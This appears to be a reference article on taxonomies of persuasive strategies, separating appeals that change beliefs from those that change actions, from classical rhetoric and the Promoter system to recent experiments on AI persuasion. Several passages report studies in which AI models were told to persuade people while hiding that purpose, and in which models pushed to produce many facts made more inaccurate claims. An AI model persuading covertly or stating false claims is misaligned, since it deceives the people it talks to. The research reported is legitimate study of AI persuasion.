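# Taxonomies of persuasive strategies: appeals that change beliefs and appeals that change actions

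## Persuasion, strategies and the difference between believing and acting

Persuasion is the attempt to influence another person's mind through communication while leaving that person some freedom to refuse. Advertisers, doctors, friends and now conversational AI systems all do it. A taxonomy of persuasive strategies classifies their methods, such as citing evidence or asking for a small favour before a larger one. Guerini, Stock and Zancanaro's 2003 taxonomy separates strategies for getting someone to believe something from strategies for getting someone to do something. Writers on rhetoric had made much the same distinction more than two centuries earlier. The distinction has since become practically important to people who study AI, because a chatbot can change a person's opinion without changing their behaviour.

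### What counts as persuasion

Suppose Maria has just earned £10 for filling in an online survey. Before she closes the page, a chatbot asks her to give £2 of it to a children's charity. The chatbot is the persuader and Maria is the target (called the "persuadee" in older works).

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where the target has "some measure of freedom". The definition includes success because the verb "persuade" implies it. If Maria listens to the chatbot and nothing in her mind changes, it has tried to persuade her and failed. Research on strategies needs a looser definition, because nobody could test whether citing evidence works if it counted as a strategy only when it worked. A strategy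 is therefore a recurring way of trying to persuade, whether or not it succeeds.

The requirement of intention excludes accidents, such as a stray remark that changes a listener's mind. How the requirement applies to a chatbot is less clear, but in practice a person has usually written the intention into its instructions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to persuade people to sign a petition and to keep that purpose hidden. Researchers can sort the models' messages by strategy without first deciding whether the models themselves intend anything.

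Persuasion differs from coercion in that it leaves the target free to choose. If the survey company held back Maria's £10 until she agreed to donate, she would probably donate, but the company would have coerced her. McKenna groups manipulation and indoctrination with coercion because all three bypass the target's freedom, though other definitions of manipulation draw the line between it and persuasion elsewhere.

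Negotiation also leaves the target free, but it works by changing the terms. A chatbot that offered Maria a place in another paid survey in return for her £2 would be bargaining with her. A persuader keeps the terms the same and tries to change how the target sees them. In practice, negotiators do both, making an offer and then arguing for its value.

The overlap with argumentation is larger. Speech-act theory, which studies what people do by saying things, treats arguing as something a speaker does and convincing as an effect on the hearer. Maria could follow a sound argument for donating and stay unmoved, or she could give because the chatbot seemed friendly, without hearing any argument. Popa (2024), in *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics*, argues that pairing arguing with convincing in this way runs into conceptual difficulties, and proposes to explain how people resolve disagreements by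 how they deal nonverbally with the evidence itself rather than by what they say to each other.

People can also give reasons without making an argument. McKenna uses a definition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which persuasion is rational if the persuader gives the target only reasons and the target changes their mind because of them. McKenna's test case is a film that shows the inside of a factory farm with hardly any narration. The film has no stated premises or conclusion, yet it seems to give viewers reasons to think that factory farming is wrong. It would be hard to classify in a taxonomy that sorts messages into "rational" and "emotional".

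### Belief, attitude, intention, action

Several different things might change in Maria as the conversation goes on, and everyday talk of "changing someone's mind" runs them together.

| Term | Meaning | In Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Holding a claim to be true | She thinks most of the money reaches children |
| Attitude | How favourably someone evaluates a thing | She approves of the charity |
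| Intention | A decision to act, before the act | She decides to give £2 on payday |
| Action | A single act | She gives £2 |
| Behaviour | A lasting pattern of acts | She gives every month |

Experimenters depart from the last row in one fixed phrase: a "behavioural outcome" is any act that they measure, even a single click.

McKenna observes that philosophers mostly take persuasion to be aimed at beliefs and perhaps intentions, while psychologists mostly study attitudes. An attitude can rest on beliefs about a thing, feelings towards it and past dealings with it. In McKenna's example, a car's owner may like it because it is reliable, because it is a pleasure to drive, or because it goes to the mountains. Changing someone's beliefs is therefore only one way to change their attitude.

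Suppose the chatbot tells Maria, "Most of the money reaches children." This is a belief-changing appeal because its immediate aim is to get her to accept a claim as true. When the chatbot asks, "Shall I set it up now or on payday?", it is making an action-changing appeal, whose immediate aim is to get her to do something. Here the chatbot gives her no reason to donate. It treats the decision as made and asks only about the date, though she can still answer "neither".

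The two lines also differ in that only the first can be true or false. Maria could check it against the charity's accounts. The second is a request to act, which can still be ill-timed, or a bad idea for someone who is behind on the rent. Reasoning about what to do has different standards from reasoning about what to believe, a point that goes back to Aristotle and that Kock builds on in *Deliberative Rhetoric*.

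The word "immediate" matters in both definitions, because the charity wants the £2 in either case. A persuader who wants action often has to change a belief first. In *Persuasion*, a University of Kansas textbook chapter, Veronica wants the others at her cafeteria table to stop eating meat, but she may first have to tell them how the animals suffer, or get them to care about it.

A single sentence can also aim to change both belief and action. Scarantino (2008), in *Persuasion, Rhetoric and Authority*, points out that saying "it is raining" to someone on their way out of the door both reports the weather and hints that they should take an umbrella. Likewise, "most of the money reaches children" is a plain statement in an annual report but closer to a nudge ten seconds after a request for £2. The wording alone does not determine a line's function, so anyone sorting strategies also has to look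 at its place in the conversation.

### What a taxonomy is for

The most modest use of a taxonomy is description. A researcher names what the persuader does at each point in a transcript, which makes conversations about different subjects comparable. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars that encourage sustainable habits, uses the literature on persuasive strategies to characterise the avatars' language, and treats their effect on people as a separate question for experiment. This separation is sensible because naming a strategy identifies what the persuader tried, not whether it worked.

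Researchers can also use a list of strategies to generate messages. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions for AI models, each based on one way of getting people to sign a petition. In one set, they told the model to supply facts and expert findings about the issue. In another, they told it to help the person plan when, where and how to act. In Maria's conversation, the first set would produce lines about child poverty, and the second would produce something like the question about payday.

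Giving the model separate instructions for each strategy lets an experiment compare them. The petition researchers assigned participants at random, with a target of 1,000 people for each strategy and 2,000 for a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in signatures between two groups is evidence about the instructions. It is weaker evidence about the strategies themselves, because a model told to use one strategy may also use another. The eighth set of instructions described the other seven strategies and let the model choose among them, which is closer to how a human fundraiser would talk.

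### Convincing the understanding and moving the will

The idea that believing and acting call for different kinds of speech comes from rhetoric, the study of effective speaking and writing. George Campbell, a Scottish minister who published *The Philosophy of Rhetoric* in 1776, listed "convincing" and "persuading" as separate effects of language on a hearer. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Rhetoric* (1842), Campbell recognised four ends of speaking, each preparing for the next: to enlighten the understanding, please the imagination, move the passions and influence the will.

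"To make me believe, it is enough to shew me that things are so," Campbell wrote. To make someone act, he added, a speaker must also show that the action serves some end that person cares about. Persuasion in this sense means stirring a desire and then convincing the hearer that the proposed action would fulfil it. For Maria, the desire might be pity for children in need, and she would need to be convinced that her £2 will help them.

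Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook that had reached its fifth edition by 1836, first covers addressing the understanding, to produce conviction, and then addressing the will, to persuade. Whately called conviction "an essential part of Persuasion". His example is an orator who wants the Greek cities to unite against the Persian invader. The orator must prove that only a joint defence can succeed, and must also rouse the love of liberty that would make the Greeks want to fight. Neither would change anything in practice without the other. Sometimes the audience already has one of the two. A preacher's congregation, in Whately's view, already knows what it ought to do and mainly needs urging to take the trouble.

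Whately also thought he knew why appeals to the will have a worse reputation than appeals to the understanding. A speaker can state a conclusion and ask the audience to follow the proof, but can't produce pity by asking for it. The speaker has to describe something pitiable and let the feeling follow, and this indirect approach looks like a trick even when it is honest.

Campbell and Whately explain action by a belief and a desire together, but a person can have both and still not act. Maria may believe that the money reaches children, feel for them, fully intend to give on payday, and then forget. Asking her "Now or on payday?" fixes a time without giving her a new belief or stirring a new feeling. Campbell and Whately are right that changing beliefs and changing actions are two separate aims, but their account of how to change actions is too narrow.

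In 1968 the Italian philosopher Giulio Preti, whose work Scarantino sets out, drew a sharper distinction between conviction and persuasion. A look at the barometer can convince me that it will rain tomorrow, Preti wrote, but this does not in itself persuade me of anything. He concluded that conviction is neither necessary nor sufficient for action. Maria, for example, could accept every claim about the charity and keep her £10, or accept none of them and give £2 to end the conversation.

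Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca fit poorly in this line, though some histories would put them next. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), they report the older view that conviction is only a first stage on the way to action, but decline to adopt it. They consider a man who knows that eating too fast is bad for him but keeps doing it. They argue that describing this as a belief that fails to produce an action isolates one belief from a larger set, since the man may also believe that eating fast saves time. On this view, if Maria agrees about the charity but keeps her money, another belief may explain why, such as that her sister needs the £2 more.

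They call an argument persuasive if it is meant to hold only for a particular audience, and convincing if it is meant to gain the assent of every rational being. They link this to the older distinction between belief and action, since an argument addressed to all people at all times can hardly be used to call for immediate action. But the two distinctions are different, so "convince" and "persuade" in their book do not refer to belief and action. The CNRS's *Persuade, Convince*, an entry in a French dictionary of argumentation, records the traditional rule that one convinces people of beliefs and persuades them to act, but adds that in practice the two words are synonyms.

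A more basic objection comes from pragmatism, the school of philosophy that ties the meaning of ideas to their practical consequences. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the pragmatist thesis that a belief is a disposition to act, from Alexander Bain through Charles Peirce to later philosophy of mind. If the thesis is right, a chatbot that changes Maria's belief has already changed what she would do in some circumstances. This is a good reason not to treat belief and action as unconnected, but a weaker objection to sorting appeals by which of the two they change, because people act on a disposition only when an occasion arises. Maria might not act on her new belief until someone next asks her for money, and the question about payday is such an occasion.

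### Why the difference matters for conversational AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured attitudes. In a typical design, used in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. AI systems moved the ratings 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The scale does not measure belief about a particular fact or what participants did afterwards.

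Yet much of the public concern is about what people do. People worry that AI will swing elections and talk fraud victims out of their savings, and both harms depend on someone casting a vote or sending money. This mismatch motivated the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate web page, entered a name and an email address, and submitted the form. In the second of its two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over the control group. The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not reliably the ones that collected the most signatures, so ranking strategies by their effect on attitudes may be a bad guide to their effect on actions.

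The nearest real counterpart to Maria's case is the final experiment by the team that tested the debaters, in which AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. These are still small acts by people who were paid to take part in a study, and the petition researchers say that more demanding behavior, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet, has yet to be tested.

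## How strategies are sorted by beliefs, relationships, emotions and setting

Marco Guerini, Oliviero Stock and Massimo Zancanaro, who studied computer interfaces in Trento, Italy, devised their taxonomy so that a program could compose persuasive messages. Most text-generating programs of the time had a simpler job, usually to inform. A program built to get £2 from Maria would also have to choose among many possible things to tell her, based on what she believes, how she feels and who is asking. It would select its strategies from the taxonomy, so each one needs a rule for when it applies, in addition to the name and definition that are enough for labelling a transcript.

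The work began with *Toward Intelligent persuasive Interfaces*, in which Guerini, Stock and Zancanaro (2002) named advertising, preventive medicine and social action as likely uses for such interfaces. They argued that a persuasive program can use arguments, appeals to emotion, and social power in the form of promises and threats. They presented the first version of the taxonomy, *Persuasion Models for Intelligent Interfaces*, at the 2003 workshop on computational models of natural argument (CMNA). They extended it in *A Taxonomy of Strategies for Multimodal Persuasive Message Generation* (2007), where "multimodal" messages combine words with other channels, such as music or an animated face. *Approaches to Verbal Persuasion in Intelligent User Interfaces*, a 2011 chapter by Guerini, Stock and seven colleagues, discusses the model alongside competing ones. The colleagues include Daniel O'Keefe,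 whose definition of persuasion McKenna uses.

### Four inputs

The model uses information about both parties' beliefs and goals, their social relations, their emotional states, and the context of the exchange.

Guerini and colleagues treat beliefs and goals as a prerequisite for persuasion. In their account, a persuader gets the target to adopt a belief, with the overall aim of bringing about an action by modifying the target's existing goals. Campbell asked much the same of orators. An orator can guess what listeners care about, but a program needs that information as data. Without a record of what Maria cares about, the charity's program can't connect the £2 to it.

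The three researchers describe a mind by its beliefs, desires and intentions, which AI researchers call BDI. Maria's opinion of the charity is a belief, her wish to help children is a desire, and her plan to keep the £10 is an intention. A programmer can then specify a strategy by which of the three it is supposed to change.

Social relations include power and shared goals. If the persuader is a car seller, the buyer has reasons for distrust that a museum visitor wouldn't have with a guide. The model also covers people outside the conversation, such as experts and the target's parents. Maria has little reason to trust a chatbot she has never used, but it could mention a children's doctor who supports the charity.

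The emotions of both the persuader and the recipient count, including those the persuader displays and those the message produces. Context is the vaguest of the four inputs because the 2011 chapter describes only the other three. Context still matters, for example in whether Maria reads the request on the last page of a survey or in the middle of a phone call.

Guerini and colleagues assume that strategies developed for people will also work when a machine uses them. They support this with the work of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in 1996 that people tend to treat computers as social actors. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular strategy will work for a machine, and one that relies on friendship or authority might not.

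### Rules, and the reasoning that combines them

The taxonomy has three layers. Direct strategies induce a belief or an action. Constraint strategies add requirements the message must meet, for instance because of the target's mood. Meta-reasoning selects, orders and modifies the strategies.

Each strategy is a rule whose conditions of use refer to the social, emotional and cognitive situation. A paper on promises and threats by Guerini and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (in *CMNA VI*, edited by Grasso, Kibble and Reed, 2006) describes such conditions in detail. For a promise to be credible, the persuader must be able to deliver the reward, the target must depend on the persuader for some goal, and both must believe this. For the promise to work, the target must also value that goal (G) more highly than the effort of the requested act (a), written V(G) > V(a). An offer of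 20 cents for carrying a heavy bag five kilometres is credible but will persuade nobody. A program therefore has to check both whether a strategy is available and whether it is likely to succeed.

Promises are close to negotiation because they change the terms on offer. Guerini and Castelfranchi still count them as persuasion, because a promise works through the target's reasoning by attaching an "artificial" consequence to the act. A schoolmate who tells a child, "Finish your homework and your mother will take you to the cinema", is pointing out a consequence that already exists, while a mother who arranges the trip as a reward is creating one.

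The same paper defines the persuader's goal in two ways. Let x be the persuader, y the target and a the act. On one definition, x intends that y does a:

INTEND(x, DOES(y, a))

On the other, x intends that y *intends* to do a:

INTEND(x, INTEND(y, a))

A persuader who aims to make a free agent act also aims at the agent's intention, because free agents act on their intentions. But a persuader can aim at the intention without aiming at the act. In one of the paper's examples, a Mafia boss's henchman offers another henchman a large reward for killing the boss. He wants to show that the other man is disloyal, not to have the boss killed, so the intention is enough. Similarly, a fundraising program can stop when Maria agrees to give if its goal is her decision, but it still has to get her through the payment page if its goal is the donation.

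Conditions can also help a program choose between strategies. Guerini and Castelfranchi order three ways of getting someone to act by what they cost the persuader:

- A simple request costs least, and presupposes that the target has no intention against the act, or none that goodwill wouldn't overcome.
- An argument presupposes that the target may be unwilling, but will come round on learning what the act would lead to.
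- A promise or threat costs most, because the persuader may have to carry it out, and presupposes that argument alone will fail.

A sensible program would use the least demanding strategy whose assumption holds. It would start by asking Maria to donate if she has nothing against donating, and argue only if she does.

The meta-reasoning layer is needed because real messages often combine several strategies. Guerini and colleagues contrast their approach with two earlier ones. Valeria Carofiglio and Fiorella de Rosis had modelled emotion in dialogue in more depth, but their system used only one strategy per turn, so they did not have to deal with how strategies interact. Chris Reed and colleagues had built a system that first produced a logical argument and then reworked it to make it more persuasive. Guerini and colleagues object that persuasion should guide the planning from the start instead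 of being added at the end.

The objection is sound. If Maria already believes that the charity is honest, arguing that it is honest won't help, however good the argument. The program has to check what she believes before it chooses to argue. On this view, argument is one of several resources for persuasion. Researchers who study argument care mainly about whether it is correct, while those who study persuasion care about whether a message is effective, and a message can be one without the other.

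### How a plan became a text

The prototype Promoter used the taxonomy. It combined strategies from several theories of persuasion in a single planning framework that was not tied to any one subject.

Programs that generate text commonly plan the content and structure, then decide how to express it, mainly by choosing words, and finally produce grammatical sentences. Promoter was distinctive in how it planned. Guerini, Stock and Zancanaro (2004) explain in *Persuasive Strategies and Rhetorical Relation Selection* that the taxonomy and a reasoning model together generate the message as a tree. Selection theorems, as they call them, then label the tree with rhetorical relations, which specify how one part of a text supports another.

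The relations come from Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s. In almost every relation, one span of text, the nucleus, makes the main point, and another, the satellite, supports it. Mann and Thompson's list distinguishes believing from acting. An "evidence" satellite makes the reader more likely to believe the nucleus, while a "motivation" satellite makes the reader want to do what the nucleus proposes. The sentence "Most of the money reaches children" could be the nucleus of a message meant to change Maria's belief, with a figure from the accounts as evidence. In a message meant to get £2 from her, it would be the satellite, and the request would be the nucleus. The planner therefore needs the message's goal before it can put the sentence in the right place.

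Word choice comes next. Expressions with the same meaning can carry different emotional weight, as "die" and "kick the bucket" do. The tree also had features for channels other than plain text. In the 2007 work, the researchers marked up messages in APML, a language for directing animated talking faces, and tried to render them automatically as kinetic typography (moving text). The words in a happy message might hop, for example.

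### Maria's case, layer by layer

The rules in this example are invented and do not come from Promoter. Suppose the charity's program has this information about Maria. She wants to help children but thinks charities waste most of what they collect, so she intends to keep her £10. She has no earlier relationship with the charity. She is tired after a long survey and can close the page at any moment.

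The program has three direct strategies:

1. *State a claim with evidence*, if the target does not believe the claim, it bears on one of her goals, and the persuader can support it.
2. *Ask for the act*, if it serves one of the target's goals and she has no intention against it.
3. *Promise a reward*, if the persuader can provide something that the target values more than what the act costs her.

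The program rules out the promise because the charity has nothing to offer Maria. The request fits her goal, but the program can't use it while she intends to keep the money. It therefore starts with the claim. If she comes to believe that the money reaches children, she no longer has a reason to keep the £10, and the program can then use the request. The program works out this order from the conditions of the two rules.

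Next, because Maria is tired, a constraint strategy limits the message to two sentences and rules out a distressing story. Meta-reasoning adapts the plan to these limits by keeping both strategies and cutting the evidence to one figure. The result might read: "Last year, we spent 85p of every pound we received on work with children. Would you like to give £2?"

A programmer could write the three rules in an afternoon without using a language model, and could then identify the exact condition that ruled out the promise.

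### Action, behaviour and attitude

The 2011 chapter also distinguishes types of inducement by how long their effects last. *Action inducement* has a short-term effect, changing one particular act that the target was planning. *Behaviour inducement* produces a lasting change in how the target acts. *Attitude inducement* produces a lasting change in how the target evaluates events, states of affairs or objects.

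Action and behaviour can be hard to tell apart when a single action has lasting consequences. Maria sets up a direct debit with one click, and money then leaves her account every month without her doing anything more. By the chapter's definitions, this is an action with a short-term effect on her, but it is worth as much to the charity as a habit of giving. Anyone evaluating a strategy should therefore record separately how long the change in the person lasts and how long the consequences last.

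Belief is not among the three. Guerini and colleagues treat belief change mainly as a means, since in their view persuasion can change what people do only by changing what they believe. When Guerini and Stock (2012) reviewed the field again in *Processi persuasivi e interfacce intelligenti persona-computer*, they listed both changing attitudes or beliefs and getting someone to perform an action as possible aims of a system. The wider list is better because a public health service may want people to know that a vaccine is safe even when it has no doses to give them.

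The distinction between action, behaviour and attitude is the first of six dimensions that the chapter uses to sort research on persuasion:

| Dimension | Options | The chapter's explanation or example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Action, behaviour or attitude | One planned act, or a lasting change in acting or evaluating |
| Means | Argument alone, or every kind of appeal | Argument may be enough when resistance is low, or when the target lacks knowledge rather than will |
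| Audience | Specific or universal | Perelman fits the message to the listeners; the psychologist Robert Cialdini's strategies use mental patterns that everyone shares |
| Form | Monologue or dialogue | A speech, or a sales conversation |
| Subject | One domain or any | A fake discount works only in selling; a fear appeal can work anywhere |
| Channel | Language alone or several channels | Text, or text with a face, music or images |

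The audience and subject dimensions are easy to confuse. The chapter lists fear appeals as universal because they suit every situation, but also says they are for "impressionable persons", so they are universal in subject but specific in audience. Even a strategy that relies on a pattern common to everyone needs content that fits the person. For example, a limited-time offer may tempt almost anybody, but not if it is for something they already own.

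Guerini and colleagues classify Promoter as a monologue system. It plans a complete message in advance, and a planner of this kind lacks the abilities needed to handle a reply from Maria, above all interpreting what she says and revising its model of her.

### Where the model breaks

STOP, a well-known program that wrote letters urging people to give up smoking, sorted smokers into categories by their answers to a questionnaire and used a different template for each category. Its knowledge came from experts on smoking, so nobody could reuse it to sell cars or raise money. Promoter had the advantage of a general framework, but the theories it drew on were not in a form that a program could use. Guerini and colleagues describe the stock of strategies in the human sciences as unstructured, with social, emotional and cognitive aspects all affecting one another. Somebody therefore has to write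 the rules. Turning a psychologist's description of guilt into a condition that a program can check takes judgement, and each new rule may interfere with existing ones.

Language models have removed much of that labour. In the petition study, instructions in ordinary prose were enough, and one version of the AI chose its own strategies, which Promoter did through meta-reasoning. But researchers can no longer read the reason for a choice from the system's rules, as they can with Promoter, and a language model's explanation of its choice may not be the real reason.

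The program also needs accurate information about the target, and better rules can't make up for errors in it. Suppose Maria trusts the charity completely and is keeping the £10 because her sister needs it. The program in the example would apply every rule correctly and still send her a figure about spending, which answers a doubt she doesn't have. Guerini and colleagues say that tailored messages need detailed models of the user. They add that a fixed model may be enough for a single message, but a conversation needs one that changes as it goes. Beliefs are hard to find out by questionnaire, and moods change between the questionnaire and the message.

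Even with a correct picture, the program would need to know how strong each strategy is, and the evidence for that is thin. O'Keefe's reviews of persuasion experiments found that using one kind of appeal instead of another usually makes little difference. The average effects, expressed as correlations, are commonly around 0.10 and rarely exceed 0.20. If half of all targets say yes, a correlation of 0.10 means that about 55 in 100 agree after the better version and 45 after the worse one. The effects also vary a good deal from study to study, and the chapter concludes that no variation in a message produces a large gain every time. An elaborate procedure for choosing between strategies may therefore add little, unless matching them to the person works much better than these averages suggest. It might, but researchers would have to show that by experiment.

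The chapter reports no such experiment for Promoter. It says that persuasive systems have "to be proven effective with real users", and lists evaluation among the unsolved problems, because the user, the task, the setting and the strategy can all affect the outcome. Tests of other systems had mixed results. DIPLOMAT, which negotiated in the board game Diplomacy by promising, threatening and explaining, outperformed its human opponents, but the players first had to learn the logical language it used. In a clinical trial with more than 2,500 smokers, STOP's tailored letters did not significantly help people to stop smoking. This may be because STOP had no explicit persuasive strategies, which would support Promoter's approach. It is equally possible that a letter is too weak to get people off cigarettes, whatever strategy it follows.

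Better data would not settle whether anyone ought to use a strategy, because a rule's conditions specify only when the strategy is likely to work. If Maria's file recorded that she was lonely, a planner could exploit that as readily as her wish to help children. Guerini and colleagues call for ethical guidelines and for planners that can reason about ethics, but general public opinion is a poor basis for writing such rules. In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, Stock, Guerini and Pianesi (2016) found that most people start with a negative attitude towards persuasion by a machine, but that this attitude does not predict what they judge morally acceptable in specific cases.

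## Appeals that change what someone believes

The charity's program opened with the claim "Last year, we spent 85p of every pound we received on work with children." For this to change Maria's mind, she first has to read and understand it. She then has to judge whether the charity would know, whether it would tell her the truth, and whether the figure supports the conclusion that most of the money reaches children, since "work with children" might include a lot of office salaries. Finally, she has to revise her belief to fit. An appeal can fail at any of these steps, and an observer would see the same result whichever one failed.

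### Evidence, experts, explanations and frames

The most direct belief-changing appeal offers new evidence, meaning something the target did not know and would not expect if the claim were false. The 85p figure is an example, but Maria can't audit the charity herself, so she has to take someone else's word for it.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton set out the form of an appeal to expert opinion as an argumentation scheme, a template for a common type of everyday argument. The source is an expert in the field that the claim belongs to, and the source asserts the claim, so the claim is plausibly true. The conclusion is provisional. Walton attached six critical questions to the scheme, and the argument loses its force if one of them has no good answer. Suppose the chatbot tells Maria that a well-known children's doctor supports the charity:

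| Critical question | In Maria's case |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | Is she a qualified and respected doctor? |
| Is the source an expert in the right field? | Does treating children teach anyone about charity accounts? |
| What exactly did the source assert? | Did she say where the money goes, or only that the charity does good work? |
| Is the source personally trustworthy? | Does the charity pay her? |
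| Do other experts agree? | What do the charity's auditors say? |
| Does the assertion rest on evidence? | Has she seen the accounts? |

The doctor does badly on the second question and probably on the last. An auditor would be the better expert, but a fundraiser might still pick the doctor because people like doctors.

An explanation changes how the target interprets evidence they already have. Suppose Maria has read that the charity's office costs doubled last year, and the chatbot explains that it paid two years' rent at once. The costs did double, but this no longer counts for much against the charity. People who think that NASA faked the moon landings often point to a flag that seems to wave where there is no air. In conversations analysed in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI model explained that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out.

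Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. "85p in every pound goes to work with children" and "15p in every pound doesn't" can describe the same charity's accounts, but the first makes the charity sound better. Readers often respond differently to the two wordings because each draws attention to a different part of the spending, although a perfectly consistent reader would respond to both in the same way.

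### How far a belief should move

Probability theory has a standard answer to how much evidence should change a belief. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

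Suppose Maria initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to the claim that most of the money reaches children. Her odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. She judges that a charity is three times as likely to report a figure like 85p if the claim is true as if it is false. Her new odds are 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is a probability of about 0.67, so she now thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

The main difficulty is estimating the ratio, taken here as three, which cannot be worked out from the formula. The charity chose which figure to publish, and wasteful charities might advertise 85p as readily as careful ones do. If so, the ratio is one and Maria should keep her estimate at 0.4.

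Repetition can also mislead her. A second, independent report with the same ratio would raise her odds to six to one, a probability of about 0.86. But if the second report is a newspaper article that copied the figure from the charity's website, raising her odds again would count the same evidence twice. This mistake is very easy to make when a chatbot produces twenty claims from a single source.

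The formula also leaves out whether Maria was paying attention and what she wants. Whether she gives at a probability of 0.67 depends on how much she cares about the cause and what else she could do with £2. The formula is a standard for revising beliefs consistently, which people meet only roughly.

### Two routes to a new belief

In the 1980s the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the Elaboration Likelihood Model, in which persuasion can take two routes. On the *central route*, the target thinks through the arguments and is persuaded if they are good. On the *peripheral route*, the target relies on a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's title. The routes are two ends of a scale, and people move towards the central end when the subject matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to think about it.

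Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 by telling students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Some heard that it could start the next year, others that it was ten years away. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments and their source, which was either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

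Because Maria is tired after a long survey and has only £2 at stake, she is closer to the second group. She is unlikely to ask Walton's questions, so the children's doctor may persuade her despite failing them.

### Facts in political conversations

Many researchers have doubted that facts do much to overcome political loyalty, and looked to storytelling or appeals to the audience's own values instead. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared these approaches in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 political positions. The researchers chose each model's persuasion instructions at random from a set of eight.

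Relative to a control group, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation, both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, despite their good reputation among campaigners.

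The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between experimental conditions. They did not randomise the number of claims directly, so other factors that vary with it could explain part of this relationship. The ratings also measure attitudes rather than beliefs.

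Increasing the density of claims reduced their accuracy. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that the fact-checking system rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

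In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. The American experiment, on the 2024 presidential race, had more than 2,000 participants. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), talking for about six minutes with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

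Arguments based on facts and evidence, such as those about policy, again persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. Nature Asia (2025) reported that, in all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but people who come across a chatbot during a real campaign may pay it less attention or be less guarded.

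Facts can shift even a belief that is closely tied to a party's identity. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a lasting rise in Republicans' belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud, which earlier studies had failed to produce.

### Arguing about conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs with evidence had failed because the evidence was too general. Two people can believe in the same plot for different reasons, and a standard leaflet may not address either person's reasons. This explanation contrasts with the common view that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy a need for control or certainty, which implies that counterevidence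 should have little effect.

Researchers asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, answering each person's own evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief fell by about 20% among participants whose theory the model argued against, and the researchers found no sign of it recovering two months later.

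*Science* issued an expression of concern about errors in the published data. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

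The finding has also held up with a newer model. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, which used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while a control group moved by 1.4 points. If one person's belief fell by that average amount, Bayes' rule would imply that the evidence was about twice as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. The change was moderate, and most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but 23% of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale finished below it.

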